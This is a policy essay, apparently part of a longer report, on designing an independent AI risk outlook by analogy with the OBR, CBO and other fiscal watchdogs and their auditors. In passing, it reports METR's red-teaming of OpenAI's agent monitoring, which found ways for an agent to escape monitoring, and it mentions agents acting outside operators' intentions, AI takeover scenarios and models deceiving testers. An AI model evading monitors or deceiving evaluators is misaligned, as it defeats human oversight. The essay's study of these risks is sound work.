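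The report did include other people's estimates. In surveys of machine learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 gave 2%. These surveys set no end date, so their figures can't be used as a 30-year estimate. A study with 80 participants came closer to what the Act calls for, with a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. But many of the participants had a background in studying existential risk, and people who choose that field may be more worried than most.

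In place of probabilities, the assessment puts the same questions to every threat: how it could unfold, what harm it could do, what could reduce it and how good the evidence is. It sorts harm into four kinds:

- **Deaths**, by order of magnitude, from millions or fewer up to billions.
- **Damage to ecosystems.**
- **Damage to economies and governments.**
- **Reduced human capability**, meaning losses in things such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

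For the last three kinds, the report covers how intense the harm would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. This doesn't produce a total to plot on a graph, but it allows comparison across threats without a common unit. It could also allow comparison across editions, if later editions keep the categories.

The AI chapter treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, since software itself causes no blast or fallout. AI might help a malicious user with a weapon, or a system in a position of influence might pursue goals that its operators never meant to give it. The chapter rates a machine launching nuclear missiles by itself as the least likely nuclear scenario, and presents as a greater concern a faulty warning system that persuades a human leader an attack has begun. On pandemics, it notes that making a dangerous molecule is much harder than knowing how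 to make one.

The chapter was much more dismissive of AI taking control from humans. It found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in the next 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment, where Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability. They also call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, meaning that experts cannot agree even on how to model it. If so, the lack of evidence for a takeover within 30 years is a weak reason to expect none, and it would have been more natural to conclude that the likelihood is unknown.

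The evidence has also changed since 2024, as Narayan's account of AI agents acting outside their operators' intentions shows. In RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) named loss of human control alongside cyberattacks and bioweapons as a potential catastrophic harm, and asked 24 American experts which laws and policies would best reduce the risks. This study is separate from the official assessment, whose 2024 verdict stands until the next edition, due in 2033 if the department keeps to the ten-year cycle.

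### What has happened since

The department published the assessment about ten months late. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, wrote in mid-November 2024 that it had come out two weeks earlier. That delay matters little for supervolcanoes, but AI can change a lot in ten months.

No one has to reply to the findings, but the Act does require some later action. According to the notes in *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary must add an annex to federal emergency plans with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. FEMA must run an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The section that requires the annex gives no date for it, so the later deadlines don't start to run until the department adds it. There is no obvious public sign that it has.

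Even a finished annex would do little about AI. It concerns food, power and medical care after a disaster, and it must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed and that the armed forces are busy elsewhere, which is sensible for a nuclear war. Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI because they could not say how a catastrophe would unfold. Their options for AI were nearly all about prevention: safer systems, human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The Act does not require anyone to consider these options, and it gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating and preparing the assessments and reports.

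FEMA, which shares the work, has meanwhile shrunk from 25,134 staff in the 2025 financial year to 20,968 in April 2026, a fall of 17%, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. The same article reports that FEMA withdrew its strategic plan even though federal law requires one. The findings come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which had already put FEMA's disaster workforce on its list of high-risk areas in February 2025. They suggest that an agency under pressure can quietly let a legal duty lapse when nobody outside is waiting for the document, though they don't show that FEMA has neglected the catastrophe assessment in particular.

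FEMA's place in government may also change. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* describes a bill that would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security, leaving two separate agencies to share a duty that falls due once a decade. Staff who write an annual report remember the last one, but by 2033 there may be few people in either agency who worked on the first assessment.

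### AI in the budget reports

Fiscal bodies already have the regular reporting cycle and legal basis that the American assessment lacks, and some have begun to cover AI. The Office for Budget Responsibility's July 2026 report has a box titled "The potential impact of AI on the labour share and tax receipts". The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with most of the rest going to owners of capital. It matters to the Treasury because the state taxes wages more heavily than profits.

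The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, with alternatives ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8. It also estimates that AI could replace the work of about 10% of the labour force in that time and assist another 30%. The effect on labour's share of income is unclear, because workers lose income when AI does their tasks, but AI can also raise the pay of the people it helps and create new jobs. The OBR's baseline therefore keeps the share roughly constant, as it has been since the mid-1980s, a period that included the spread of computers.

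The box then tests a much worse case, in which wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76 and profits rise to match. The OBR puts the average tax rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits. Moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits therefore lowers tax revenue by about 3.8% of GDP, from about 38% to under 35%. The loss happens to be about as large as the fiscal gap in the OBR's baseline, although it would build up over decades.

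This is a stress test at the upper end of what economists have modelled, and the result depends heavily on the OBR's simplifying assumption that GDP stays at its baseline level, which isolates the effect of who receives the income. But AI that took over half of the work now paid in wages would probably make the economy bigger. If productivity grew 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the central estimate for ten years, which is the top of the OBR's range, GDP would end up about 6% higher. At the scenario's lower tax share, that would replace roughly half of the lost revenue. Public-sector pay and pensions would probably rise too, so the gain to the budget would be smaller. The budget could also be worse off than the scenario shows, since the OBR notes that some profits might end up offshore or in forms that existing taxes miss, and that higher unemployment could raise spending.

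The July 2025 report that Reynolds cited presented AI as a possible help to the public finances, whereas the 2026 box describes a way AI could seriously harm them.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has gone less far. The summary of its 2026 outlook lists wider use of generative AI as one reason for faster productivity growth in the later years, alongside an ageing population that slows the growth of the workforce. The summary puts no figure on the AI effect, so readers can't tell from it how much the debt projection relies on AI.

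The most detailed American work comes from outside government. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, built a model of the federal budget over ten years and ran four scenarios through it. One is a broad rise in productivity of the traditional kind, one disrupts the labour market, one mainly improves health, and the last combines all three. A productivity boom of the sort that comes once in a generation could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. But the authors found that side effects particular to AI could take back more than half of that gain:

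- People live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years.
- Income moves from wages to less heavily taxed capital.
- Displaced workers claim more income support.
- Interest rates rise, so the government pays more on its debt.
- An AI arms race pushes up defence spending.

The assumption about GDP growth mattered more than any other, as it does in most fiscal projections. The paper, funded by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, is a one-off and has no official status. But it shows that a fiscal body could produce a set of AI scenarios with tools much like those it already has, and publish the same set every year.

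### What a budget leaves out

AI raises productivity in all four of the Brookings scenarios, and none of them includes an AI disaster. A fiscal model would be a poor tool for showing one. Harris and colleagues count longer lives as a cost, which is correct for a budget because retired people receive more than they pay in. By the same arithmetic, a disaster that killed mostly pensioners would reduce spending and projected debt.

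Loss of control is even harder to fit into a fiscal report. The OBR's most pessimistic AI scenario still assumes a British government that sets and collects taxes in 2075. If people lost the ability to direct powerful AI systems, that assumption might fail, and estimates of tax receipts would then mean little. A fiscal body could estimate the cost of the early stages, such as a failed power grid or a financial market collapse, but its revenue projections would not show whether people were still in control.

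Misuse shows up in a budget only when it costs the state money. If criminals use AI to steal from private companies, the public finances may show slightly less corporation tax and perhaps some extra police spending. A near miss doesn't show up because it costs nothing. If a testing team catches a model helping with a biological weapon and stops it in time, that may be the most important AI event of the year, but it won't appear in the accounts. Of the four kinds of harm in the RAND assessment, a budget captures part of the damage to economies and governments and very little of the rest.

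Monetary estimates can cover somewhat more than tax and spending. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such an exercise could estimate the cost of insured deaths and building damage, and it avoids the argument over probability because it assumes the event happens. It would still struggle with uninsured harms and with human extinction, which would leave no insurers or claimants.

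The fiscal bodies could do the economic part of the job well if specialists described how AI systems might develop or fail. The OBR already works this way on climate. It takes the path to net zero emissions, including how fast Britain will switch to electric cars, from the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that advises the government on carbon targets. It then works out what happens to fuel duty and other taxes. On current figures, those receipts fall from 1.6% of GDP in 2030-31 to 0.5% in 2075-76. The OBR could cost AI scenarios in the same way, but Britain has no statutory counterpart to the Climate Change Committee to supply them.

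## How independent would the authors have to be?

Any government that set up a body to write an AI risk outlook, or to supply the OBR with AI scenarios, would call it independent. But independence involves several powers, and a government can give up some while keeping others. For example, it could let MPs veto its choice of chair but still control the budget, or guarantee the budget but refuse access to data. An outsider can check who appoints and dismisses the authors, who pays them, what information they can demand, who controls publication, and whether they may recommend policy.

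### Jobs and money

A committee of three people leads the OBR and is responsible for its forecasts. The Chancellor appoints its members, usually for five years, but cannot appoint or dismiss them without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. George Osborne, the Chancellor who created the OBR, wanted there to be no doubt about its independence, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026).

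The leaders of the House and Senate appoint the CBO's director for four years, and either chamber can vote to remove the director. New Zealand's Secretary to the Treasury is a public servant, and the Public Service Commissioner recommends candidates to the cabinet. That makes it harder for a finance minister to appoint an ally, but the Secretary still has to work with the minister after signing a pessimistic statement. David Miles, one of the OBR's three leaders, told MPs that Britain would have a similar problem if civil servants judged whether the government had met its fiscal rules, because they would have to tell their own minister when he had failed.

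Cutting a watchdog's budget seldom makes headlines the way firing its head does. Laura van Geest, who used to run the CPB, the Dutch fiscal forecaster, told the Treasury Committee that underfunding such a body is a bigger risk than firing its head. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, said in the first of the four hearings published as the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that some European governments had silenced their fiscal watchdogs by underfunding them. In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding its own science advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but left its founding law in place.

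The OBR gets its budget from the Treasury, whose plans it assesses. The Treasury has set it at £6.372 million a year until 2027-28, with no increase for inflation, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Hughes and Sir Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, both said they had always had enough money. But if a hostile Chancellor slashed the budget, the Treasury Committee could only protest. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending and has about 950 staff, is better protected because a commission of MPs sets its budget.

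Chote was fairly relaxed about the risk of the Treasury squeezing the OBR's budget, because the Treasury needs the OBR's forecast to produce its own Budget. An AI risk outlook would lack that protection, since no minister would need it to do their job and several might find their job easier without it. So the case for letting MPs set the funding is stronger for an AI risk outlook than for the OBR.

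The OBR had 55 staff in March 2026, against about 2,000 at the Treasury. Congress gave the much larger CBO about $70 million in 2024. The OBR is smaller partly because it relies on specialists in the tax and welfare departments, whose work Chote once put at 125 full-time posts, while the CBO makes its own revenue forecasts. Elmendorf, the former CBO director, would give the OBR its own tax forecasters, mainly to make its numbers more visibly separate from the government's. Tom Josephs, another of the OBR's leaders, preferred the present arrangement because, he said, the departments know the tax system best and change their models when the OBR asks. New Zealand has no separate office for its long-term statement, so Treasury staff write it.

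### Data, contact and advice

The 2011 Act gives the OBR a right to all the government information it reasonably needs, and lets it demand an explanation from whoever holds that information. Josephs said that fiscal bodies abroad complain about access to information more than anything else, at least where they comment on a finance ministry's forecast instead of producing one. The OBR writes the official forecast, so the Treasury would harm its own Budget by withholding figures.

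Close contact with government can expose the OBR to pressure. *Treasury criticised by MPs over call to change Office for Budget Responsibility’s independent forecasts*, in Civil Service World, reports MPs' finding that in 2014 Danny Alexander, then the minister in charge of public spending, asked for more than factual corrections to an OBR report. Yuan Yang, an MP on the Treasury Committee, cited an adviser to Jeremy Hunt, Chancellor from 2022 to 2024, who said that Hunt's team had brought the Chief Medical Officer to a meeting to talk about musculoskeletal disorders as they tried to persuade the OBR about growth. Miles replied that most of what departments send is information, not lobbying. The OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers, and its leaders report that nobody in government pressed them to change a conclusion in 2025-26.

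Elmendorf was stricter at the CBO. His analysts talked to civil servants about data, but he himself never spoke to the head of the president's budget office. An AI outlook's authors could not avoid senior people so easily, because they would have to negotiate access with company executives. They could at least publish a log of their contacts with companies as well as ministers.

Chote told MPs that 42 of the world's 55 or so fiscal councils recommend policies. The OBR and the CBO don't. Torsten Bell, then a Treasury minister, defended the British rule to the Treasury Committee. He argued that the OBR has unusual power because it writes the forecast on which ministers base the Budget, so it should stay well away from judging policy. By the same reasoning, an AI office whose outlook ministers were free to ignore could say more about policy than the OBR does.

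| | OBR | CBO | New Zealand Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The Chancellor, with MPs' consent | Leaders of the House and Senate | The cabinet, on the Public Service Commissioner's recommendation |
| Who sets the budget | The Treasury, for three years at a time | Congress | Parliament, on ministers' proposal |
| Staff | 55 | More than five times the OBR's | No separate staff for the statement |
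| Data | Legal right to government information | Legal right to ask government agencies | Already holds much of it |
| Publication | OBR, now through the government's website | CBO | Treasury; the minister presents it |
| Policy advice | None, and no assessment of alternatives | Options without recommendations | Options in the statement; advises ministers daily |

### The OBR's worst year

The OBR's forecast stays secret until the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025 someone guessed the file's web address at 11:35, and people reached it another 43 times by 12:07, according to the BBC. The OBR had set up its website badly and had not been hacked. Hughes asked the OBR's non-executive members to investigate. They called the leak the worst failure in the body's 15-year history, and he resigned on 1 December, the day they finished. The government's National Cyber Security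 Centre later found far more early visits than the first inquiry had.

The OBR had kept its own website outside the government's network, partly to demonstrate its independence, but it could not afford to defend the site properly. The Treasury therefore published the March 2026 forecast for the OBR on GOV.UK, the government's main website, where the OBR's later market-sensitive reports will also appear. The OBR was already using the Treasury's computer network and payroll service. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, stressed that the Treasury did not interfere with the forecast's content, and there is no reason to doubt this.

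The arrangement would be riskier for an AI outlook, because a department could delay it for months and blame website problems, whereas nobody can delay the OBR's forecast for long without delaying the Budget. The government could still host the outlook if the law fixed the publication date in advance and let the authors publish elsewhere when the department missed it.

The delay in replacing Hughes exposed another weakness. The Treasury did not start recruiting until 20 February 2026 and left the job open for more than six months before naming a candidate. Miles and Josephs ran the OBR in the meantime. John Grady, a Labour MP, argued that the Act requires a chair and that the office was not properly constituted without one. A Treasury official replied that the Act allows for vacancies. MPs approved the economist Jonathan Haskel as chair in July.

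Nothing suggests that the Treasury stalled on purpose. But the MPs' veto only lets them reject a candidate, so a government that disliked an AI outlook could do it a lot of damage by leaving the top job empty. A legal deadline for nominations would help, especially if the office's own board could appoint an acting head once the deadline passed.

The press carried so much speculation about the forecast before Budget day that Hughes wrote to the Treasury Committee to correct it. The Dutch CPB had dealt with leaks more bluntly, by telling ministers that it would immediately publish anything they leaked. The leaks continued, so it began publishing its early forecast every August. The same threat might discourage a department or company from briefing journalists on only the reassuring parts of a draft AI outlook.

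The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (September 2026) rejected any fundamental reform. Witnesses had suggested smaller changes. Hughes thought MPs should at least have a right to be consulted on the OBR's funding, and van Geest wanted the Chancellor to warn them of any large cut. Hillier pointed out that both ideas are limited because a government with a big majority also has a majority on the committee. Chote replied that the committee had still acted independently for years. It has, though no Chancellor has yet tested its independence by cutting the OBR's budget.

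### The complaint about unelected forecasters

Some politicians think the OBR already has too much independence. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former transport secretary, called it an "unelected institution dictating the limits of government ambition". John Glen, a Conservative former Treasury minister, said he deeply respected the OBR but asked whether a Chancellor could now disagree with it in practice, whatever the law allows. Luke Murphy, another Labour MP, worried that Chancellors choose policies that the OBR will credit with growth within five years over ones that would do more good later.

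Defenders reply that the OBR decides nothing. A House of Lords committee called it a referee that checks whether the government follows its own rules, and added that ministers may disagree with the result, according to Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published*. Bell said that debt and higher borrowing costs limit ministers, and would do so without the OBR. Debt interest had risen by 2% of GDP.

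The defenders are right about the law and the debt, but the critics are right that the OBR has influence. Most of it comes from the pass-or-fail line in the fiscal rules. Chancellors drew that line and left themselves very little room above it. Miles illustrated the effect with a forecast that moves from £5 billion inside the government's target to £5 billion outside it. The chance of meeting the target might fall from 51% to 49%, and the newspapers would report that the Chancellor had gone from success to failure.

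An AI outlook would acquire the same kind of influence if a law tied action to a number in it, such as by requiring a pause in deployment once a risk estimate passed a threshold. Its authors would then face Haigh's complaint from ministers who wanted growth and companies with a product to launch. An outlook that only informs would face less opposition but be easier to ignore. Politicians who want the stronger version should set and defend the threshold themselves, so that the authors only have to estimate the risk.

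### Evidence that only the companies hold

The OBR asks other parts of the state for its numbers, but whoever writes an AI outlook would have to ask private companies that have their own dealings with governments. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that buys an AI system and hopes its maker will invest in the country has two reasons to be embarrassed by an official report on the system's dangers.

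If a parliament copied the OBR's right of access word for word, the authors could read AISI's files and find out what ministries had bought, but they could not demand a single document from OpenAI. A law for AI would need to go further and give them:

- **Access to models**, including models that a company uses internally and has not released.
- **Test results, incident records and monitoring logs**, with the failures left in.
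- **Interviews with staff** whom the authors choose, and legal protection for people who answer.
- **A penalty for refusal** large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Asking for evidence of failures matters because people tend to volunteer good news. Chote recalled that before each forecast the Treasury would bring papers on how its new measures would help the economy. He did not think that in ten years it had ever brought one about an earlier measure that was working less well than expected. AI companies would presumably do the same and send the evaluations that their safeguards passed.

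Most of these companies are beyond the reach of British law, but Britain has some leverage as a customer because a ministry can refuse to buy from a developer that won't open its records to the outlook's authors.

Outside researchers can find problems when they have access to a company's systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the exercise began. But METR did this work with OpenAI's agreement, and an annual outlook can't depend on the company inviting its authors back each year.

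Contact between staff and evaluators can also go badly wrong. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

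An outsider cannot tell from this who is right. But on either account, the company's own policies limited what its staff could tell an evaluator, and the company decided whether they had broken those policies. A statute could set the limits publicly instead. It could list what an employee may give to the outlook's authors, name the officials who may receive it, and bar the employer from punishing anyone who follows those rules. Companies would benefit too, because an employee who sent secrets anywhere else would not be protected. California's SB 53 already protects some staff who report catastrophic risks to public authorities and certain colleagues, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator like METR.

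### What the public version leaves out

Authors with these powers would soon hold material that they should not publish. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

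Withholding the methods was sensible because thieves could follow a published method. Most readers lost little. A bank's security team still learned that it should move to the newer standards quickly, and both companies had brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. Leaving out the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. It gives attackers less information, but a hospital with old equipment can't tell whether its systems are at risk.

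The companies also chose what to leave out, and readers had to take their word for the rest until someone else had checked. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber agency, which the US government had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. An AI outlook could provide this kind of check routinely. Its authors would see the evidence, leave the method unpublished, and publish a signed judgement of how serious the problem is and who has checked it.

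Parliament should be able to see more than the public. Britain already has a suitable model in the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who read secret material and publish reports with asterisks marking the cuts. The same group, or one like it, could receive the full AI outlook. The firms and public services that have to repair the damage need a third version, detailed enough to act on and sent to as few recipients as possible.

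In an AI version of New Zealand's signed statement on security omissions, the authors could also state how many findings they had held back, the general subject of each, and the date when they would reconsider each omission. For example, publishing an attack on a form of encryption may do little harm once most of the world has stopped using it.

Trade secrets are a harder problem than security, because companies will be tempted to mark anything unflattering as confidential. The authors should decide what goes in, and a company that objects should have to persuade a judge. The authors should also keep as little sensitive material as they can. An office that could not protect one file on Budget morning should not store a working attack on a bank's encryption. Its staff should read the most dangerous material at the company or at a security agency and leave it there.

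### Where to put the job

| Host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | MPs set the budget; long habit of criticising departments | Mostly examines what government has already done; no right to companies' data |
| AI security institute put into law | Can test frontier models itself | Sits in a department that promotes AI; needs companies' goodwill |
| New office | The law can settle every power at the start | No reputation, and a struggle to recruit |
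| Parliamentary body | Does not answer to ministers | In Britain, the government's majority usually extends to committees |
| Fiscal institution | Established independence and a fixed cycle | Economists, with a remit limited to public finances |

The fiscal institution is the easiest to rule out as sole author. The OBR could estimate the fiscal cost of other people's AI scenarios, but it has 55 staff and already has plenty of critics, and judging whether a model might deceive its testers is very different work from forecasting fuel duty. A body that reports to the legislature suits the United States much better than Britain, because Congress is separate from the president and the CBO has shown both parties over 50 years that it will publish findings they dislike. Its first director, whom Democrats had chosen, soon published a very negative review of a Democratic president's proposals.

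AISI is the obvious candidate in Britain because it already tests models, and Parliament should probably give it a statutory basis in any case. But its access to models is still voluntary, so it has a reason to soften its criticism of a company's current model if it wants to see the next one. Legal powers would reduce that problem, but AISI would still be assessing risks that its own tests had missed.

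The NAO has no such ties, and its head alone decides what it investigates. It could judge well whether departments had prepared for AI, but would be less suited to writing about things that haven't happened yet.

That leaves a new office, which Policy Exchange proposed in a broader form. It could be small if it copied the OBR's division of labour. AISI would do the testing, as the tax department runs the tax models, and would have a legal duty to help. A few dozen people in the new office would question the results, commission outside work and sign the outlook. A commission of MPs would set the budget. Based on the OBR's figures, the office might cost £6 million or £7 million a year. It could cost a good deal more, because the OBR already finds it hard to match private salaries for economists, and AI researchers earn far more. Many recruits would come from the AI companies and expect to go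 back. Hughes and Josephs both worked at the Treasury before they joined the OBR, so a shared background need not stop a watchdog from being independent. Still, the office should publish its staff's shareholdings and make senior people wait before they take a company job.

Smaller countries could not staff two bodies. New Zealand might do better to have its Auditor-General or its Treasury write a short AI outlook using test results from AISI or another foreign institute. Its authors would then be independent of their own ministers but would depend on a foreign government for the test results.

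## What can an auditor check in a report about the future?

Independent authors still make mistakes, so someone else has to check their work. For ordinary accounts, an auditor compares the reported figures with evidence such as invoices, contracts and bank balances, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects", meaning free of errors big enough to mislead a reader. Even a favorable opinion does not guarantee that the accounts are right. Auditors test only a sample of transactions, because testing them all would cost too much, and they can miss a fraud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

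An auditor can check what New Zealand paid in pensions last year against records, but there are no records yet against which to check a projected debt of 200% of GDP in 2065. Under ISAE 3400, the international standard for examining projections, an auditor may comment on whether the assumptions are a reasonable basis for the figures and whether the figures are calculated properly. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the projected results will occur.

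Waiting until 2065 would not settle the question either. If a government raises the pension age in 2044 and debt ends up at 90%, that would not make the projection wrong, because it assumed unchanged policy.

An auditor can still check four things: the data that go into a report, the process and models that turn the data into results, the disclosure of assumptions, and the accuracy of the authors' past forecasts.

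### Why GAO gives no opinion on 75-year projections

The U.S. Treasury's *Statements of Long-Term Fiscal Projections* run to 2100 and carry a warning that they are "neither forecasts nor predictions". The Treasury estimates that keeping debt from rising as a share of GDP over that period would require tax rises and spending cuts averaging 4.7% of GDP. The statements are part of the federal government's annual accounts, which GAO, Congress's auditor, must examine by law. GAO has never given an opinion on the projections, which first appeared in 2015, and declined again in March 2026.

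An auditor who is satisfied gives a clean opinion, and one who is satisfied except on particular points gives a qualified opinion. GAO issued a disclaimer, which means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion and that any undetected errors could be both large and widespread, according to GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026). An auditor can issue a disclaimer without having found a mistake.

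The main reason was Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Current law limits how fast Medicare's payments to hospitals and most other providers rise each year, and the projections assume that these limits will last for 75 years. Officials expect that, unless American health care changes fundamentally, the limits would probably not be viable indefinitely, and either patients would get worse care or Congress would have to pay more. If the limits do not last, officials calculate that Medicare's shortfall over the period would be $12.8 trillion larger than the $60.4 trillion in the main statement, according to GAO's *Independent Auditor's Report*. GAO can check the arithmetic of both projections, but no document can show whether Congress will still be enforcing the limits in 2070.

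The other reason was that the government cannot fully reconcile its budget deficit with its accounts, which casts doubt on some of the historical figures used in the projections. Better record-keeping could fix this problem but would not remove the doubt about Medicare.

An auditor can give a clean opinion on accounts that include projections decades ahead. GAO counted 15 large agencies with clean opinions for 2025 and noted an exception only for the health department's social insurance statements. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, is one of the 15, and its accounts include 75-year projections. Those projections assume that pensioners will receive their full benefits even after the main pension trust fund runs out, which is expected to happen by 2033. Under current law, the programme's revenue would then cover only about 77% of those benefits. The government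 discloses this assumption, and the accounting rules allow it. A clean opinion on a projection therefore shows that the agency followed the rules and explained its assumptions, but not that the projection will prove accurate.

A disclaimer can still be useful. GAO has also issued one every year for 28 years on the government's accounts for past years, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Management's Discussion and Analysis*. Serious problems at the Department of Defense are among the main causes. The audits have led parts of that department to find more than $16 billion of property, equipment and inventory that it had not been tracking. Readers of the long-term projections also learn which number to distrust and roughly how wrong it could be.

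### New Zealand's commentaries

New Zealand's Auditor-General takes a less formal approach. No law requires him to check the Treasury's long-term statements, and the Treasury sought no formal feedback on its first two, in 2006 and 2009, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Part 3*. His office chose to publish commentaries on the 2013, 2016 and 2021 statements.

The first two commentaries both complained that the projections showed little beyond the effects of ageing. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Commentary on He Tirohanga Mokopuna* (2017) says that the country faced a more uncertain future and a broader set of challenges than the projections showed. For example, the 2016 projections did not show how a major earthquake would affect the public finances. The Office warned that decision-makers could dismiss such projections too easily.

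By 2021 the Treasury had made several of the changes that the Office of the Auditor-General wanted. It took more outside advice on modelling and built a second model, in which people work, spend and invest less when taxes rise. It used this model to test the effects of recessions, earthquakes, droughts and floods. It did not act on suggestions to measure financial sustainability in more ways or to count the assets of the New Zealand Superannuation Fund, a state fund that will help pay for pensions, when calculating net debt. Counting them would cut projected net debt in 2061 from 197% of GDP to 159%, a figure that the Treasury published only in a background paper. This list of changes comes from the office's *Commentary on He Tirohanga Mokopuna 2021* (2022), so the office is describing its own influence.

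The 2022 commentary gave no assurance, and officials did not check either model line by line. They explained that the new model's interlocking equations would take more time and specialist knowledge to review in detail. They relied instead on documents, conversations with Treasury staff and advice from Norman Gemmell, a professor of public finance. Even so, they found plenty to criticise:

- **Borrowing.** The older model assumes that governments will borrow to cover every deficit, and then borrow again to pay the interest. By 2061 interest costs more than pensions.
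- **Interest rates.** Both models keep interest rates above economic growth in most or all years, which makes debt harder to escape. The reverse was true in many countries after the Second World War and after the 2008 financial crisis.
- **Shocks.** The Treasury called the public finances "relatively resilient" to disasters, but it tested disasters separately and assumed that the government would raise taxes after each one.
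- **Testing.** The new model needs more than 30 input assumptions, and the Treasury had done little to test how reliable they were.

The office concluded that the Treasury may have overstated how large an adjustment the country needs, but was reassured that the two models gave similar results. Government spending excluding interest rises by 7.1% of GDP between 2030 and 2061 in one model and by 7.2% in the other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it probably comes from health spending, which accounts for more than half of the increase and is identical in both models in 2030, 2045 and 2061.

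The Auditor-General's office planned another commentary, on the 2025 statement, for the year to June 2026 (Office of the Auditor-General, *Strategic priority 2*). The office's *Draft annual plan 2025/26* (2025) warned that a new Auditor-General, due to start in July 2025, might change the programme. No commentary seems to have appeared since, and because the check is voluntary, letting it lapse would break no law. The Public Service Commission's *Treasury Performance Improvement Review 2026* (2026) praised the Treasury for raising public awareness of long-term fiscal challenges, but it reviews the whole department and does not replace a check on the projections.

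### Who chooses the reviewer

In Britain, the OBR's non-executive members must appoint an outside reviewer at least once every five years. They chose Kevin Page, formerly Canada's first parliamentary budget officer, for the 2014 review and the OECD for the 2020 one. Laura van Geest's review, the third, was published in February 2025. She found that the OBR had "successfully navigated" several years of crises and had emerged stronger, according to the OBR's *External reviews*. She made 11 recommendations on its independence, analytical infrastructure and impact. By July 2025 the OBR had carried out those on independence and was working on the rest.

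These reviews examine the institution and do not certify its figures. Another weakness is that the OBR's own board picks the reviewer. All three choices were respectable, but Page and van Geest had run similar bodies and probably sympathised with the OBR's difficulties. Letting the government choose would be worse. In 2015 the Chancellor ordered a separate review from the Treasury's chief economic adviser, who worked for the department whose plans the OBR judges.

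An earlier British arrangement failed in a more instructive way. Between 1997 and 2010, the National Audit Office examined only the forecast assumptions that the Treasury submitted. It usually found them reasonable, but Tetlow later told Parliament that the official forecasts had been too optimistic.

The United States has a better model for checking assumptions. About every four years, the independent, bipartisan Social Security Advisory Board appoints a technical panel of outside specialists. The panel reviews each assumption behind the pension projections, including birth rates, life expectancy, immigration and wages, and recommends its own values where it disagrees. Social Security's trustees can ignore the advice. In 2024 they cut the long-run birth rate they assume from 2.0 to 1.9 children per woman, after previously keeping it above outside panels' recommendations. A panel like this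 has a narrow job and no loyalty to the authors, and it gives readers an alternative set of numbers.

### Marking old forecasts

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), its latest yearly check on its own accuracy, covers 2024-25. In March 2024 the OBR had forecast borrowing of £87 billion, and the government borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts were almost exactly as forecast, but spending was £64 billion higher. Part of the extra spending came from inflation and interest rates, and part from ministers' decision in autumn 2024 to raise departmental budgets. The OBR could not have included that decision because it has to base its forecasts on stated policy.

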